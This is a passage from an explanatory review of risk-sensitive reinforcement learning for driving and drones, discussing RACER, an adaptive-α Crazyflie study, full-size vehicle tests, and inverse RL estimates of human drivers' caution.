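| CVaR with a Gaussian critic | 253, 2.33 m/s | 445, 3.85 m/s |
| RACER | 69, 6.81 m/s | 100, 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122, 6.10 m/s | 165, 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108, 6.92 m/s | 152, 4.67 m/s |

Both additions reduced rollovers, and the version without adaptive limits had fewer than half as many as SAC. In a separate sweep, RACER with α at 0.1 was faster than a risk-neutral version and failed far less often, but it slowed sharply when α was 0.05 or lower. The Gaussian critic trained unstably, which is a further reason to doubt that a Gaussian suits returns that include crashes.

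Caution made the final policy faster here, although it increased driving time in most of the simulations described earlier. This is probably because failures interfere with learning. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that squared-error training is very sensitive to rare failures, so a critic that learns only the mean return makes larger errors elsewhere.

In one simulated rollover, only one member of the ensemble predicted the failure. The mean return stayed high, while the CVaR fell immediately. This is how the design should work, but the warning depended on a single network.

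RACER needs some actions that are known to be safe, such as driving slowly. On a public road, driving slowly is not always safe, for example when a car stops in the middle of a junction. Stachowicz and Levine say that RACER reduces failures but does not provide the kind of safety constraint that a full-scale vehicle would need.

### A drone that adjusts its own α

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) flew a 27.5-gram Crazyflie quadcopter through obstacle courses 10 metres square. Its four lasers, one on each side, have a range of 4 metres, but the drone can miss an obstacle between the beams. A laptop ran the policy and sent velocity commands by radio.

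The policy is an IQN trained in a simple two-dimensional simulator, with a new random α for each episode. In flight, a rule sets α from the learned distribution. At each step, the program measures how far the lower half of the quantiles spreads below the median:

spread = (2/N) Σ (qᵢ − q_median)², summed over the lowest N/2 quantiles

It then updates two weights. If the spread has grown since the last step, w₁ falls and w₂ rises, each by half the increase, and the reverse happens if the spread has shrunk. The risk level is

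α = (e^w₁ + 0.1·e^w₂) / (e^w₁ + e^w₂)

which stays between 0.1 and 1. Liu and colleagues call this a forecasting method, but the successive changes add up to the difference between the current spread and the spread at take-off. The rule therefore has no memory of what happened in between, and a drone that takes off in a tight corner treats that level of uncertainty as normal. Like RUDC's tail variance, the spread also falls to zero once crashes fill the tail, which would raise α just when a collision has become likely.

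The researchers flew the adaptive version and two fixed-setting versions on three courses, flying each version nine times on the first course and three times on each of the others. The table lists the number of collisions and the average time of successful flights.

| Setting | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1 of 9, 10.1 s | 1 of 3, 12.5 s | 3 of 3 |
| α = 0.1 | 0 of 9, 14.4 s | 0 of 3, 16.7 s | 0 of 3, 21.5 s |
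| Adaptive α | 0 of 9, 12.3 s | 0 of 3, 13.4 s | 0 of 3, 18.0 s |

The risk-neutral drone collided in 5 of its 15 flights, while the two cautious versions, one adaptive and one with α fixed at 0.1, had no collisions. If the flights were independent, chance would produce such a gap about 4% of the time. But three of the five collisions happened on one course from the same starting point, so the flights were not fully independent. Fifteen flights without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 18%. The adaptive version was 15% to 20% faster than the one with fixed α.

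The flights did not include a moderate fixed α such as 0.25, which might have performed as well as the adaptive rule. In simulation with twelve obstacles, the adaptive drone reached its goal in 70% of layouts and collided in 15%, compared with 67% and 25% at a fixed α of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues later found that a rule of this kind did no better than the best fixed level. When Liu and colleagues added a U-shaped obstacle, every version got stuck in it. They think such shapes were rare in training, and changing α cannot produce a manoeuvre that the policy never learned.

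The drone's test conditions differed from those of road driving. Its obstacles were stationary, a motion-capture system supplied its exact position, and it could stop at any moment without endangering anyone.

### Full-size vehicles

Reinforcement learning has controlled full-size cars since at least 2018. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a two-seat electric car learned to follow a lane on a 250-metre route in a handful of trials. A safety driver took over whenever it left the lane and could not recover. The car was trained with DDPG, which maximises the mean return without learning the return distribution.

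Duan and colleagues tested a policy with a distributional critic on a full-size SUV, a Changan CS55. As in their highway simulation, the actor maximised the mean return, so this did not test risk-sensitive driving. The SUV drove on a two-lane park road 170 metres long with two speed bumps. The policy controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. Traffic software generated the surrounding cars.

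The SUV changed lanes smoothly to pass simulated cars that were stationary or moving at 3.6 or 7.2 km/h, and it stayed in its lane behind a simulated car moving at 20 km/h. The steering lagged the commands by about 0.1 seconds. In one run, the researchers turned the wheel by hand four times, once to about 50 degrees, and the policy brought the SUV back on course each time. The paper describes seven runs of about half a minute each, or roughly 1.2 km in total. These runs show that a policy trained in simulation can steer a real vehicle despite delays and disturbances. There were no other physical cars on the road, so the runs did not test how the policy handles a driver who might not yield.

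The reported gains of the newest CVaR planners, RUDC from Li and colleagues and RiSE-Drive from Zhao and colleagues, come from simulation or recorded drives. Using such a planner on a real road would add another source of error, because the learned distribution describes the simulator's traffic and vehicle dynamics.

A risk criterion might also provide a margin against that error. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proposes to train with the average cost and deploy with the average of the worst costs. Its theorem says that the deployed policy meets its cost limit in the real world if

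cost reduction from the cautious policy ≥ L · ε

where ε measures the gap between simulation and reality, and the constant L converts that gap into cost. The condition is sensible but hard to check, because a designer has to bound the gap before knowing how much caution is enough.

One co-author of the EQN study by Hoel and colleagues has worked in vehicle automation at Volvo Group Trucks Technology since 2007, but this does not show that Volvo's trucks use risk-sensitive action selection. None of the tests above involved a vehicle in commercial service. Evidence of commercial use would have to specify whether the vehicle selects actions by mean return or by a risk criterion.

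### How cautious people are

Human driving could indicate how cautious an autonomous vehicle should be. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended an earlier study by Majumdar, Singh and others that inferred people's attitudes to risk from how they drove. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the costs that would explain people's behaviour, and standard versions assume that people minimise their average cost. Singh and colleagues instead assumed that people follow some coherent risk measure, and inferred both the measure and the costs.

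Ten participants used a steering wheel and pedals in a commercial driving simulator. They had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly held its speed, accelerated or braked, with a 30% chance of each, or changed lanes, with a 10% chance. The researchers told the participants about these manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for about a minute to provide training data and another minute for testing.

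Using any coherent risk measure is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution in some set, so the risk-sensitive model had to learn which set of probabilities each person seemed to use. The risk-neutral model used the true probabilities and learned only the costs. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leading car more accurately than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% smaller and 10.6% smaller on average. For relative speed, its errors ranged from 0.3% larger to 23.1% smaller. The improvements were largest for the most cautious drivers.

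Participants differed widely. The risk-sensitive model classed one driver as highly risk-averse and another as risk-neutral. On average, the first stayed about six car lengths behind the leading car and the second about three. When the risk-averse driver was close to the leading car, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking, while the risk-neutral model assigned a high probability to moving closer. The risk-sensitive model's worst errors for the risk-averse driver came when the cars were far apart and little was at stake.

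It is less clear that the model measured attitudes to risk. The cautious driver behaved as if the probability of braking were between 50% and 85%, when it was really 30%. Under CVaR, the set of probabilities always includes the true ones, but this driver's set did not. The driver may have overestimated how often the leader braked, which could easily happen after one minute of practice. Another participant seemed to regard braking as very unlikely but was unsure how often the leader would accelerate. Singh and colleagues describe this as a different form of aversion to uncertainty, but it could also be a mistaken belief.

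The researchers also argue that costs alone cannot explain such behaviour. For the most cautious driver, the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive models learned similar cost weights, yet the risk-sensitive model predicted much better. This is some evidence against relying only on a larger penalty. However, the researchers chose the cost terms by hand, and a different set might have helped the risk-neutral model. Drivers faced no physical danger in the simulator, and the instruction to stay close encouraged tailgating.

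### Whose caution should set α

Copying human caution has some appeal because other road users expect cars to behave roughly as people do. Bernhard allowed some safety-envelope violations because a much more cautious car would disrupt traffic. The spread among ten participants suggests that passengers would disagree about any single setting.

How cautious a given α makes a planner depends on the rewards. The most cautious person in a driving game allowed for an 85% chance of an event whose true probability was 30%, which corresponds to a CVaR α of about 0.35. In the go-or-wait example, a planner with that α would still go at crash probabilities up to 1.3%, or one crash in 77 crossings. Singh and colleagues inferred costs and risk attitudes together, so a planner that used only the risk attitude would not reproduce the person's driving.

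Human judgements also include errors, and a vehicle with better estimates should use those instead. If the participant who seemed to discount braking really did so, a planner that imitated those beliefs would be least prepared for the event most likely to cause a collision.

The strongest objection is that the passenger gains the seconds saved by going, while another driver, a cyclist or a pedestrian bears part of the risk without having agreed to it. The driving game put nobody else in danger, so we cannot learn from it how much risk people would impose on others, or how much they should be allowed to impose. A fleet also repeats the same choice across many drives, so a setting that seems reasonable for one trip can lead to regular crashes.

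Passengers could reasonably set their own preferences for delay and comfort, while an operator or regulator limits the danger to others. A single α applied to a single return cannot separate these decisions. Kamran and colleagues' planner comes closer because its safety layer works the same way at every α. A passenger could adjust α in such a planner without weakening the checks that protect other people, though someone accountable to those people would still need to approve the layer's assumptions.

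Measurements of human caution may be more useful for predicting other drivers than for setting a vehicle's own α. A cautious driver brakes early and leaves a gap, while a risk-neutral one may keep coming, and a planner that can tell them apart needs less caution toward both. The driving game does not test this, because the leading car did not respond to the participant. Singh and colleagues propose studying drivers who react to one another next, and plan to test their algorithms on an autonomous car.
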